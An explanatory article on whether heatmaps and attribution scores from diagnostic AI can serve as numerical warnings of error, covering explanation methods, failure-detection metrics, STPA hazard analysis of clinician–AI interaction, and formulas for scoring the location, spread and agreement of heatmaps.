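# Using explanations of diagnostic AI as numerical warnings of risk

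## What is an explanation of a clinical AI output, and how could it warn of danger?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in medical data, such as an X-ray or a set of blood results, and returns a likely diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Many of these systems add an explanation, such as a heatmap over the image or a score for each laboratory value, meant to show what the output was based on. These explanations are usually meant for clinicians, but some researchers have proposed that a program could also reduce an explanation to a number and raise a warning when the number looks bad.

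Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) describe such a case in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. A classifier receives a magnified photograph of an atypical naevus, an irregular-looking but benign mole, and labels it melanoma with high confidence. Two explanation methods each mark the parts of the picture that mattered to the label. The area marked by both methods is 0.363 of the area marked by at least one. Hagiwara and colleagues count 0.4 or less as low agreement, so this score prompts the clinician to look again instead of accepting the label.

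Here the confidence was high, the label was wrong, and a number taken from the explanations signalled a problem. But the case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average overlap across the 40 test images was 0.13. This image had much better agreement than most, and a cut-off of 0.4 would send the great majority of images back for review. Hagiwara and colleagues also caution that two methods can disagree about a correct diagnosis, and can agree when both reflect the same biased model.

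### Explanations to read and explanations to measure

Software of this kind is called a clinical decision support system (CDSS), and it gives a clinician advice about a specific patient. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a systematic review, requires the advice to be individualised and actionable. *User-Oriented Requirements for Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Sepsis*, a research protocol, traces the idea to the 1970s and to MYCIN, a program that used if-then rules to advise on treating infections. Anyone who doubted MYCIN's advice could read the rule it had applied. Because a neural network has no such rule to read, an explanation of its output has to be computed afterwards.

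A radiologist who sees a heatmap beside the word "pneumonia" judges whether the bright patch is in a sensible place. That judgement draws on years of training, but it varies between readers and with the time of day. An explanation signal is a number computed from one or more explanations and used as a warning. A program can compute it for every patient without a human reader, and a hospital can check later how often bad values went with bad diagnoses. But the number reflects only the clinical knowledge its designer built into the formula.

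*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) show that an explanation can have either property without the other. If a model relies on a scanner artefact and the heatmap highlights that artefact, the explanation is faithful but implausible. It is plausible but unfaithful if the heatmap highlights the tumour when the model used something else. They consider the second case more worrying because it looks just like a good explanation. They also describe an experiment in which several heatmap methods gave similar pictures even after the experimenters had replaced the model's learned weights with random ones.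 A number computed from such a picture would measure the edges and textures of the image rather than anything about the model.

### How the main methods work

Most of the methods below produce attributions: a score for each pixel, word or clinical variable saying how much it contributed to the output.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is one of the most common methods for producing medical heatmaps. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces small grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how sensitive the score for a class, such as melanoma, is to changes in each grid, and averages that sensitivity across the grid to get a single weight. It then adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero, so the map shows evidence for melanoma but not against it. The map is also coarse. In the networks Selvaraju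 and colleagues used, it has only 14 × 14 cells, and the software stretches it to cover the whole image.

Integrated gradients works on the input itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the real input $x$, adding up the gradient of the model's output $F$ along the way:

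$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. The choice of baseline affects the scores. If the baseline is black, a truly black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero whatever its role in the model, which is a problem when the image shows a dark mole.

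LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a model's output for one case using only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some words or image patches hidden, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example of a model that predicts flu, sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

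SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input variables as the players and the model's output as the payout. The share of variable $i$, its Shapley value, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

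where $F$ is now the set of all variables and $f(S)$ is the output expected when only the variables in $S$ are known. In words: reveal the variables one at a time, note how much the output moves when variable $i$ appears, and average over every possible order.

In an invented example, a sepsis model has two variables, blood lactate and blood pressure. With neither known for a patient, the expected risk is 10%. With only the patient's lactate known, it is 30%; with only the blood pressure, 20%; and with both, 70%. If lactate comes first, it adds 20 points and blood pressure then adds 40. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 points and lactate then adds 50. A variable's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is (20 + 50)/2 = 35 points for lactate and (40 + 10)/2 = 25 points for blood pressure. The two values add up to the 60-point difference between 10% and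 70%.

Few models accept missing values, so SHAP software often estimates the output "expected when only the variables in $S$ are known" by filling in the other variables with values from other patients. This treats variables such as lactate and blood pressure as unrelated, although they are related in very sick people.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example that is relevant to the mole. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley method gives each input half, because the output rises only when the second input is added, and each input comes second in half of the possible orders. Both answers are correct under their own definitions, so methods can disagree because they define credit differently,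 even when nothing is wrong with the model.

Concept activation vectors explain a network's output in terms of concepts a clinician would recognise, such as the spiky margin of a lung nodule, rather than pixels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) feed the network example images that show the concept and random images for contrast, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their internal activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. Because even a random set of images yields some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

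### Four things a warning could be about

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. Warnings require a slightly finer distinction, because an alarm computed from an explanation could mean any of four things.

It could mean that this output is wrong: the mole is not a melanoma.

A warning could mean that this explanation may mislead. The diagnosis might be correct while the heatmap gives the clinician a false idea of what the diagnosis is based on. Hagiwara and colleagues present their melanoma case mainly as a risk of misinterpretation, so even a flawless warning of this kind would not have to predict diagnostic errors.

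An explanation could show that the model relies on the wrong evidence. Aktas and colleagues cite models that detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. Such a model is often right, but it endangers patients who have not been treated yet, because they have no drain. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in a text classifier with 94% accuracy on held-out data. It distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity partly by the word "Posting", which came from the message headers.

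It could also mean that the model no longer suits the patients it is used on. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) took a network trained on X-rays from one American hospital and ran it on X-rays from another. Its sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008.

Each meaning needs its own evidence. Checking a warning of wrong outputs requires a true diagnosis for each case, while checking a warning of misleading explanations requires clinicians to read the explanations. Researchers might test for a shortcut by removing the drain from the image and seeing how the score changes. Evidence about fit has to come from groups of patients, since no single X-ray can show that a population has changed. Hazard analysis, the engineering practice of working out how a system could cause harm, can help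 decide which alarms are worth having.

### Detecting failures: an example with ten cases

Wrong outputs are the easiest danger to measure. Failure detection means identifying which individual outputs are probably wrong without knowing the true diagnosis. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) describe the usual arrangement in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, where the system gives every output a confidence score, accepts those above a threshold and refers the rest to a person.

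The simplest score is the decision margin, the distance between the model's score and its decision threshold. Chapagai and colleagues measure it in log-odds. For a predicted probability $p$ and a threshold $t$,

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the model reports the disease when $m$ is positive. With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.9 gives a margin of about 3.0, and a probability of 0.1 gives about −1.4. The sign is the decision and the size, $|m|$, is the confidence.

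Here are ten invented cases, sorted from most to least confident. Three of the outputs are wrong.

| Case | Size of margin | Output | Error rate if the model keeps only the cases down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | correct | 0% |
| B | 3.6 | correct | 0% |
| C | 3.2 | wrong | 33% |
| D | 2.7 | correct | 25% |
| E | 2.2 | correct | 20% |
| F | 1.8 | correct | 17% |
| G | 1.3 | correct | 14% |
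| H | 0.9 | wrong | 25% |
| I | 0.5 | correct | 22% |
| J | 0.2 | wrong | 30% |

The failure-detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The 7 correct and 3 wrong outputs form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Two correct cases rank above C, six above H and seven above J, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scores.

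The last column is the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. The risk is 30% when the model keeps every case and 20% when it keeps only the more confident half. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reduces the curve to one number, where lower is better, by averaging the risk over every possible stopping point. The average is 0.19 here. It would be 0.065 if the three errors had come last, and its expected value for a random order is 0.30.

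Both measures depend only on how confidence ranks the cases. Bernhardt and colleagues show this with two simulated models that give identical answers. One model's probabilities are well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.02 between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The other compresses those probabilities into the range from 0.9 to 1, which makes it overconfident and raises the gap to 0.45. Both models have a failure-detection AUROC of 0.82. Another weakness, specific to the risk-coverage curve, is that a more accurate model gets a lower curve even if its confidence is no better at finding errors.

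### What the explanation has to add

Most of the argument for these warnings depends on whether the explanation adds information beyond the model's confidence. The model already produces its confidence with almost no extra computation, so an explanation signal that merely repeats it is a slower way of getting the same list of cases.

In the ten cases, a signal's own AUROC does not show whether it adds anything to the margin. A signal that ranked the cases exactly as the margin does would have a respectable AUROC of 0.71 and add nothing. If a signal caught H and J and moved them to the bottom of the list, the AUROC would rise to only 0.76, because those two were already near the bottom. Catching only C, the confident mistake, would instead raise it to 0.95. An explanation could therefore be most useful for catching confident mistakes. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes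 that medical imaging models are often overconfident even when they are wrong.

Results with other signals give reason for doubt. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets, and none of the advanced ones consistently beat the plain probability the network assigns to its own answer. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise concludes from the wider literature that elaborate alternatives rarely do better at this task.

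There is also a mathematical reason for doubt, at least for one common design. In networks that average their final grids and pass the result through a single linear layer, Grad-CAM is the positive part of an older heatmap called the class activation map. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the values of that map, added up over the image, are proportional to the class score minus a constant, so the map is in effect the score spread over the image. The heatmap can still show where the evidence lies, which the score cannot. Two X-rays may have the same score even though the evidence is in the lung in one and in a corner marker in the other, and no measure of confidence based on that score alone can separate them.

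Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, strengthen the hopeful case. They show that a confidence score, a single number taken from the network's output, barely responds to some changes in the network's internal features. A score they built from those features matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 tests on shifted image data. The features therefore contain information that confidence leaves out. Their score is not an explanation, though, and the tests they highlight used everyday photographs.

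Chapagai and colleagues built one error detector from confidence measures alone and another that also used the share of the heatmap falling on the chest, adjusted for the chest's size in the image. They compared the two at three sites. Adding the heatmap measure never raised the failure-detection AUROC by more than 0.011. They tested only this one summary of an explanation, and they note that others might behave differently, including disagreement between explanation methods, which was the signal in the melanoma case.

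## Which dangerous situations should a warning detect?

Whether a warning looks good or bad depends on the danger it is meant to catch. For example, a hypothetical signal might flag 20 of 100 diagnoses. If only 2 of those 20 diagnoses are wrong, 18 of the 20 warnings are false alarms and the signal looks poor. If the danger is instead that clinicians misunderstand the heatmap, and they did so in 12 of the same 20 cases, the signal looks useful. The danger also determines the response. A diagnosis that may be wrong needs a second reader, but if only the heatmap is misleading, the software could hide it.

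In the study that included the misdiagnosed mole, Hagiwara and colleagues identified dangers using a form of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook* that STPA covers both component failures and unsafe interactions in which no component has failed. A clinician misreading an accurate heatmap is an example of such an interaction, since the software worked as designed.

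### The four steps of STPA

*System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms for an analysis of decision-support software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable, such as an injury. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough.

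In the second step they draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.

The third step is to check each instruction in the diagram for unsafe control actions. An action can be hazardous if it is omitted, if it is given at all, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. A full description has four parts: the source, the type, the action and the context. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives the example of a computer that commands a car to shift into park while the car is moving. The context matters because the same command is harmless in a stationary car. People can be the source too. In an example from *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025), a hospital's IT team fails to create an alert for patients who have taken a drug for a set time without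 the required laboratory test.

Finally the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen.

### Losses and hazards in computer-aided diagnosis

Hagiwara and colleagues name four losses: harm to the patient (L-1), delayed or incorrect treatment decisions (L-2), loss of the clinician's trust in the system (L-3), and inaccurate or unreliable diagnoses (L-4). They connect these losses to five hazards.

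| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| H-1: the clinician relies too heavily on the system (automation bias) | L-1, L-2, L-3 |
| H-2: the clinician is biased against the system's advice (algorithm aversion) | L-1, L-2, L-4 |
| H-3: the system's explanations are inconsistent or unclear | L-2, L-3, L-4 |
| H-4: communication between clinician and system breaks down | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 |
| H-5: the clinician's understanding does not match the system's output | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 |

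Some of these choices are debatable. The table links algorithm aversion, but not automation bias, to inaccurate diagnoses, although a clinician who accepts a wrong label has made an inaccurate diagnosis. The table also counts lost trust as a loss in every case, which is odd because clinicians ought to lose trust in a system that is often wrong.

Each hazard has a matching constraint, a rule that would prevent it. For H-3, the system must provide consistent and clear explanations. This rule contains no number, so the hazard analysis doesn't define how much two heatmaps must agree. Hagiwara and colleagues set the 0.4 cut-off from the melanoma case separately, when they designed their experiment.

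Their control structure has three main parts. The clinician starts the system, asks for clarification, verifies the output and makes the final diagnosis. The diagnosis system analyses the patient's data and produces an output, and an explanation module inside it gives the reasons for that output. The patient, the imaging equipment and the treatment appear in the diagram only for context.

From this structure they take five actions to examine: the system gives a diagnosis, the clinician requests clarification, the module gives explanations, the clinician verifies the diagnosis, and the clinician decides. Checking each action against the four ways of being unsafe produced 12 unsafe control actions, numbered UCA-1 to UCA-12. These five are the most relevant to explanation signals:

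- UCA-2: the system gives an incorrect or misleading diagnosis.
- UCA-8: the explanations are unclear, incomplete or conflicting.
- UCA-10: the clinician does not adequately review or verify the output.
- UCA-11: the clinician relies on the output without checking the reasoning behind it or considering alternatives.
- UCA-12: the clinician disregards the system's recommendations entirely.

It is unusual to treat an explanation as a control action, because an explanation informs the clinician without instructing anyone. Hagiwara and colleagues themselves describe the module as providing feedback. In the fourth step, Thomas and colleagues list four classes of cause: unsafe behaviour by the controller, faulty feedback, a fault on the way from the controller to the thing it controls, and unsafe behaviour by that thing. Under their scheme, a bad heatmap would be a cause of UCA-10 or UCA-11. If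 a conflicting explanation is unsafe in itself, every conflict should trigger an alarm, but if it is one possible cause of a clinician's mistake, only the conflicts likely to mislead someone should.

Hagiwara and colleagues then wrote 22 loss scenarios. In one, the explanation is technically correct but does not fit how the clinician thinks about the problem, so the clinician misinterprets it. They sorted the causes into four areas: limits of the algorithm, limits of computing resources, gaps in the interface design, and clinicians' trust. They concentrated on the interface and trust because those most directly affect the interaction between clinicians and the AI.

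### From conflicting explanations to a harmed patient

Hagiwara and colleagues connect the mole case from the opening example to UCA-8 and UCA-10. The details of the clinician's behaviour below are invented to fill in each step of the chain.

1. The system labels a benign mole melanoma with high confidence (UCA-2).
2. The explanation module produces two heatmaps that only partly coincide (UCA-8), which puts the system in hazard H-3.
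3. The clinician looks at one of them. It covers the mole's irregular border, which is what a dermatologist would look at, so the clinician concludes that the model used the border. The other heatmap points elsewhere. The clinician's idea of what the system did may now be wrong (H-5).
4. Because the reason seems sound, the clinician does not examine the mole as carefully as usual (UCA-10) and accepts the label (UCA-11, H-1).
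5. The diagnosis is wrong (L-4), a surgeon removes a harmless mole (L-2), and the patient has a wound, a scar and some weeks of fear (L-1).

If the system had instead called a real melanoma benign, the same steps would end in a delayed cancer treatment.

Step 3 is essential because two conflicting heatmaps harm a patient only if someone draws a false conclusion from them. In the hazard table, H-5 leads directly to patient harm, but H-3 does not. An agreement score measures only step 2, so its value as a safety warning depends on how often step 2 leads to the later steps. Harm may not follow, because the clinician might become more careful after seeing both heatmaps, or a pathologist might examine the tissue and correct the mistake.

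Evidence from another disease, prostate cancer, suggests that a misleading explanation can do damage. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines Paige Prostate Suite, commercial software that reads digitised slides of prostate biopsies in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. When the software flags a slide as suspicious for cancer, it marks the single spot it rates most suspicious. In an earlier retrospective study that the paper describes, a pathologist had correctly called a slide cancerous. The software also flagged the slide, but it marked benign tissue. After seeing the mark, the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign.

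This is only one pathologist and one slide, but it shows why a misleading explanation deserves its own warning. The software's classification was correct, so even a perfect detector of wrong outputs would not have given a warning. A signal about the explanation would at least have targeted the right danger.

It is less clear whether agreement between displays would have worked as that signal. Paige later added a tissue map, which leaves every suspicious area visible and fogs out the rest. Jia and colleagues describe a patient whose slide held a 0.6 mm area of cancer. The single mark was on benign tissue, while the map included both the cancer and some benign areas. It seems likely that the marked spot was among those benign areas, since both displays come from the same software. If so, the two displays agreed on a place where there was no cancer.

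### The six guidelines and the warnings they call for

Hagiwara and colleagues derive six design guidelines from the unsafe control actions they identified. The last column below is an assessment of how far an explanation signal could help with each guideline.

| Guideline | Unsafe control actions it answers | Use of an explanation signal |
|---|---|---|
| G1: make explanations clear and interpretable | UCA-7, 8, 9 | Little. Two methods can agree on a heatmap that nobody understands. |
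| G2: report the system's status and reliability openly | UCA-2, 3, 4 | Some. It could add a second measure of reliability beside the confidence score. |
| G3: let clinicians ask for more explanation | UCA-5, 6 | None. This needs a way to ask and a useful answer. |
| G4: encourage appropriate trust and reflection | UCA-10, 11, 12 | Some. It could prompt a second look. |
| G5: keep explanations consistent and mark discrepancies | UCA-8 | Direct. An agreement score measures the discrepancy. |
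| G6: limit mental load and fit the clinical workflow | UCA-6, 10 | None, and another number on the screen could add to the load. |

UCA-1 is the only one of the 12 that no guideline answers.

Hagiwara and colleagues argue that explanation consistency contributes to G2, G4 and G5, which together address seven of the 12 unsafe control actions. But their table of interface features lists the agreement score only under G5, which addresses only UCA-8. The table lists status indicators and the confidence score under G2, and prompts and reminders under G4. In one passage they also say that consistency signals support G1, because low agreement could trigger a written clarification. In that case, the clarification itself would support G1, and the score would only determine when to show it.

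G2 is a partial fit at best. It addresses actions that include delayed outputs and unclear statements of confidence, and comparing heatmaps does not help with delays. To help with UCA-2, an incorrect diagnosis, the agreement score would have to detect errors that the confidence score misses.

The unsafe actions in G4 are difficult to detect because they are things clinicians do. A program that compares two heatmaps has no information about whether the clinician checked the slide, glanced at it or ignored the software. It can issue a reminder when checking seems especially important, but to detect UCA-10 a hospital would need records of behaviour, such as how long clinicians spend on each image and how often they accept wrong advice. For UCA-12, a warning could do harm by giving clinicians who already distrust the system another reason to ignore it, particularly if the cut-off flags most images.

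That leaves G5 as the best match, but the match is somewhat circular, because the analysis defines inconsistent explanations as a hazard and the agreement score then detects them. A developer could satisfy the guideline by removing one of the two heatmaps, which would remove the conflict from the screen without making the patient any safer. G5 partly guards against this by requiring the interface to show discrepancies clearly, but that requirement applies only to the methods the developer chooses to run.

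### How other safety methods approach the same problem

Hagiwara and colleagues compare STPA with three alternatives by how explicitly each represents the interaction between people and AI. They rate STPA "explicit", HAZOP (an older method based on guide words) and SMART (a toolset for analysing risks in health software) "moderate", and AMLAS (a process for assuring machine-learning components) "minimal". The ratings are their own judgements, and they did not try the methods side by side on one system.

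In the prostate study, Jia and colleagues used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems. A team with clinical, machine-learning and safety backgrounds mapped the route from biopsy to final report, then asked what would happen if the information passing along it were missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect. They found eight hazards. Four were missed cancers at the level of the slide, false alarms at the same level, a disputed grade and a late output. The other four concerned what the software shows the pathologist: a misplaced mark, or a tissue map that covers too little, too much or entirely the wrong tissue. The method found these dangerous explanations quite readily, although it has only a "moderate" rating.

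The team also ranked the hazards by combining how likely each was with how serious its consequences would be. They rated a missed cancer as unlikely but potentially fatal, which made it a moderate risk overall. They rated the misplaced mark as unlikely and negligible in severity, because pathologists in the hospital rarely relied on the mark alone and now had the tissue map too. They added that they would have to raise this rating if pathologists came to trust the mark and stopped searching the rest of the slide. The STPA hazards for computer-aided diagnosis have no such ratings, so a hospital limited to one warning could not use them to decide which to choose.

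SHARD has the weakness here that Hagiwara and colleagues point to. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore over-reliance and under-reliance, and that their probabilities describe how the software behaves, not how well pathologists catch its mistakes. Yet how severe the misplaced mark is depends entirely on how pathologists use it. The two methods are more useful together, because SHARD ranks what can go wrong with the output and the other method describes how a person might respond to it.

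AMLAS guides developers through making a machine-learning component and helps them assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) show where explanations fit into such an argument in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. Their neural network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Its AUROC is 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, which is easier to interpret. Because they chose the less transparent model, they needed other evidence that it worked sensibly.

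Jia and colleagues used three kinds of explanation. The first traced a wrong prediction back to the training patients who had influenced it most. Three of the 15 most harmful training examples were patients whose breathing tube had to be reinserted within 48 hours, which helped persuade the team to remove all such patients from the training data. The second was a set of attributions averaged over the whole dataset. Sedation level, the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air and the ventilator's mode scored highest, as clinicians would expect, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The third was a search for the smallest changes that would reverse a prediction. For one patient, at least five variables had to change, which suggests that the prediction did not depend on a single measurement, though the team says that one patient is not enough to show the model is robust.

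These explanations provide evidence about the model before a hospital uses it, but none of them warns clinicians about the next patient. An averaged attribution can reassure a regulator that the model generally uses sensible variables, even if the model goes badly wrong on an unusual case. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety on their own. One reason they give is that explanation methods describe a model's behaviour but cannot justify it, so clinicians still have to judge whether it is acceptable.

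Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations to the documents that NHS safety standards already require. Rankings of influential variables would go into the hazard log, which records known dangers and the controls against them. This reverses the order of STPA, which starts by identifying hazards, because a surprising ranking could reveal a hazard that nobody had listed. The proposal is conceptual, and its worked example is a simulated sepsis alarm.

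### Dangers outside the analysis

Hagiwara and colleagues deliberately excluded poor data, algorithm failures and problems with imaging equipment. Their analysis includes incorrect diagnoses, as UCA-2, and lists algorithmic limits among the loss scenarios, but it does not examine why a model goes wrong. It therefore leaves out shortcuts, such as the chest drain, and distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. Explanation signals might be especially well suited to detecting these two dangers. Both could be present even when the heatmaps are clear and consistent and the clinician reads them correctly.

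A warning based on explanations would also miss some dangers that arise elsewhere in the hospital. In the prostate study, one hospital removed patients' identities from slides before sending them to the software. This created a new danger, which no heatmap would reveal, that a result would be returned to the wrong patient. At the VA, Thomas and colleagues found three or four people looking after thousands of decision-support rules, with no group responsible for checking whether the rules remained useful. The IT team learned of faults mainly when users chose to report them. An explanation-based warning would need the same care as any other alert, including checks that its cut-off still suited the patients.

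Hagiwara and colleagues concede that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but they also claim that theirs covers the full space of interaction failures relevant to the workflow. The second claim is too strong, because their list of failures depends on the control structure they drew, and a different team could draw it differently. They acknowledge that workflows vary between healthcare settings.

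More importantly, STPA gives good reason to worry that conflicting explanations will mislead clinicians, but no evidence that a low agreement score identifies the cases in which they do. Hagiwara and colleagues only hypothesize this connection, and no clinicians took part in their experiment. A direct test would record which cases clinicians misunderstood and compare the scores for those cases with the scores for the rest. The result would depend on how the score was computed, since developers can derive many different numbers from the same pair of heatmaps.

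## How is an explanation turned into a number?

Hagiwara and colleagues scored the misdiagnosed mole by how much two heatmaps overlapped. A designer can compute many other numbers from the same maps, and some will look reassuring when others do not. Suppose a photograph of a mole is divided into ten equal cells. The mole fills cells 1 to 4, and the other six show healthy skin. Two explanation methods each distribute 100 units of attribution over the picture.

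| Cell | 1 (mole) | 2 (mole) | 3 (mole) | 4 (mole) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 30 | 20 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Map B | 10 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

### Location

The simplest measure of location is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest value on the map lies inside the relevant region. Map A peaks in cell 1, on the mole, so it is a hit. Map B peaks in cell 5 and is a miss. The result depends only on the location of the highest value.

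The share of attribution inside the region, calculated from every cell, is 64% for map A and 42% for map B. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) instead reports the share outside an annotated area of disease, which would be 36% and 58% here.

A large share means little if the region is also large. A map with the same value everywhere would put 40% of its attribution on this mole, because the mole covers 40% of the picture. Anatomical enrichment corrects for this:

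$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside the region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

Map A scores 0.64/0.40 = 1.6, and map B scores 0.42/0.40 = 1.05. A score of 1 means the map puts no more weight on the region than an even spread would. The highest possible score is 1 divided by the region's share of the image. That maximum is 2.5 for this mole, 1.67 for a chest that fills 60% of an X-ray, and 50 for a nodule that fills 2%. A score of 1.6 is therefore close to perfect for the chest and very poor for the nodule.

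Designers usually treat a high value as a sign that the model used evidence from the right part of the body. The model may still have interpreted that evidence incorrectly, for example by classifying a harmless shadow in the lung as pneumonia.

### Spread

Other signals measure how concentrated a map is. If $p_i$ is the share of attribution in cell $i$ and there are $n$ cells, the normalised entropy is

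$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

It is 1 when every cell has the same share and 0 when one cell has everything. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, runs the other way: it is 0 for an even map and approaches 1 for a concentrated one. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest,

$$G = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,p_{(i)} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Map A has an entropy of 0.83 and a Gini index of 0.48. Map B has almost the same values, 0.82 and 0.50, although it peaks on healthy skin. Neither formula uses the position of the cells, so shuffling them would leave both numbers unchanged.

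A concentrated map is meant to indicate clear evidence, and a diffuse map is meant to indicate that the model found nothing specific. But the expected spread also depends on the disease. A small nodule should give a concentrated map and fluid throughout both lungs a diffuse one, so a fair comparison needs cases with the same diagnosis. A map concentrated entirely on a scanner mark would also get an excellent score, even though the mark isn't evidence of disease.

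### Agreement between explanations

The overlap score in the melanoma case is the intersection over union (IoU). The program first turns each map into a set of selected cells, for instance those with at least half the map's highest value. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{number of cells selected in both maps}}{\text{number of cells selected in at least one map}}$$

Map A selects cells 1, 2 and 5, and map B selects cells 2 and 5. They share two cells out of three, which gives 0.67.

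Another option is to take the same number of top cells from each map. The top three are 1, 2 and 5 for map A and 2, 5 and 6 for map B, so the overlap is two out of three, again 0.67. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) uses this measure to compare LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on chest X-rays, varying the percentage of pixels counted as top. The percentage matters because larger selections overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 10% of the pixels share about 10% of their members, and two of 50% share about 50%.

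Cosine similarity needs no selection. It treats each map as a list of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and measures how similar their proportions are:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The result is 0.83 for maps A and B, where 1 would mean identical proportions. The largest values dominate it. Spearman's rank correlation looks only at order. If $d_i$ is the difference between a cell's rank in one map and its rank in the other, and there are no ties,

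$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which gives 0.78. Every rank counts equally, so in a real image thousands of faint background pixels can outweigh the few that matter.

High agreement should mean that the account of the evidence does not depend on which method the developer chose. Chapagai and colleagues used "agreement" differently, for the correlation between two methods' enrichment scores across many X-rays. This correlation shows whether the methods rank the X-rays similarly, but two maps of the same patient can have equal enrichment even if one highlights the left lung and the other the right.

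### Stability

A stability score compares the explanation of a case with explanations of nearly the same case. If $A(x)$ is the map for input $x$, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are slightly altered copies, then

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{sim}\bigl(A(x), A(x_j)\bigr)$$

where "sim" can be any of the agreement measures above. Suppose that five copies with small changes in brightness give similarities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.40 and 0.94. The average is a fairly comfortable 0.84, but a designer who used the lowest value would get 0.40 and might raise an alarm.

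A low score should mean that the explanation depends on details that ought not to matter. This holds only if the model's output stayed about the same, because if a small change in brightness also reversed the diagnosis, a good explanation would have to change too.

The program can also rerun the method on the same case. LIME's results can differ between runs because it draws its altered copies of the case at random. Using more copies makes LIME steadier without changing anything about the model or the patient. Grad-CAM involves no random sampling, so repeated runs normally give the same map and this version of the test is uninformative.

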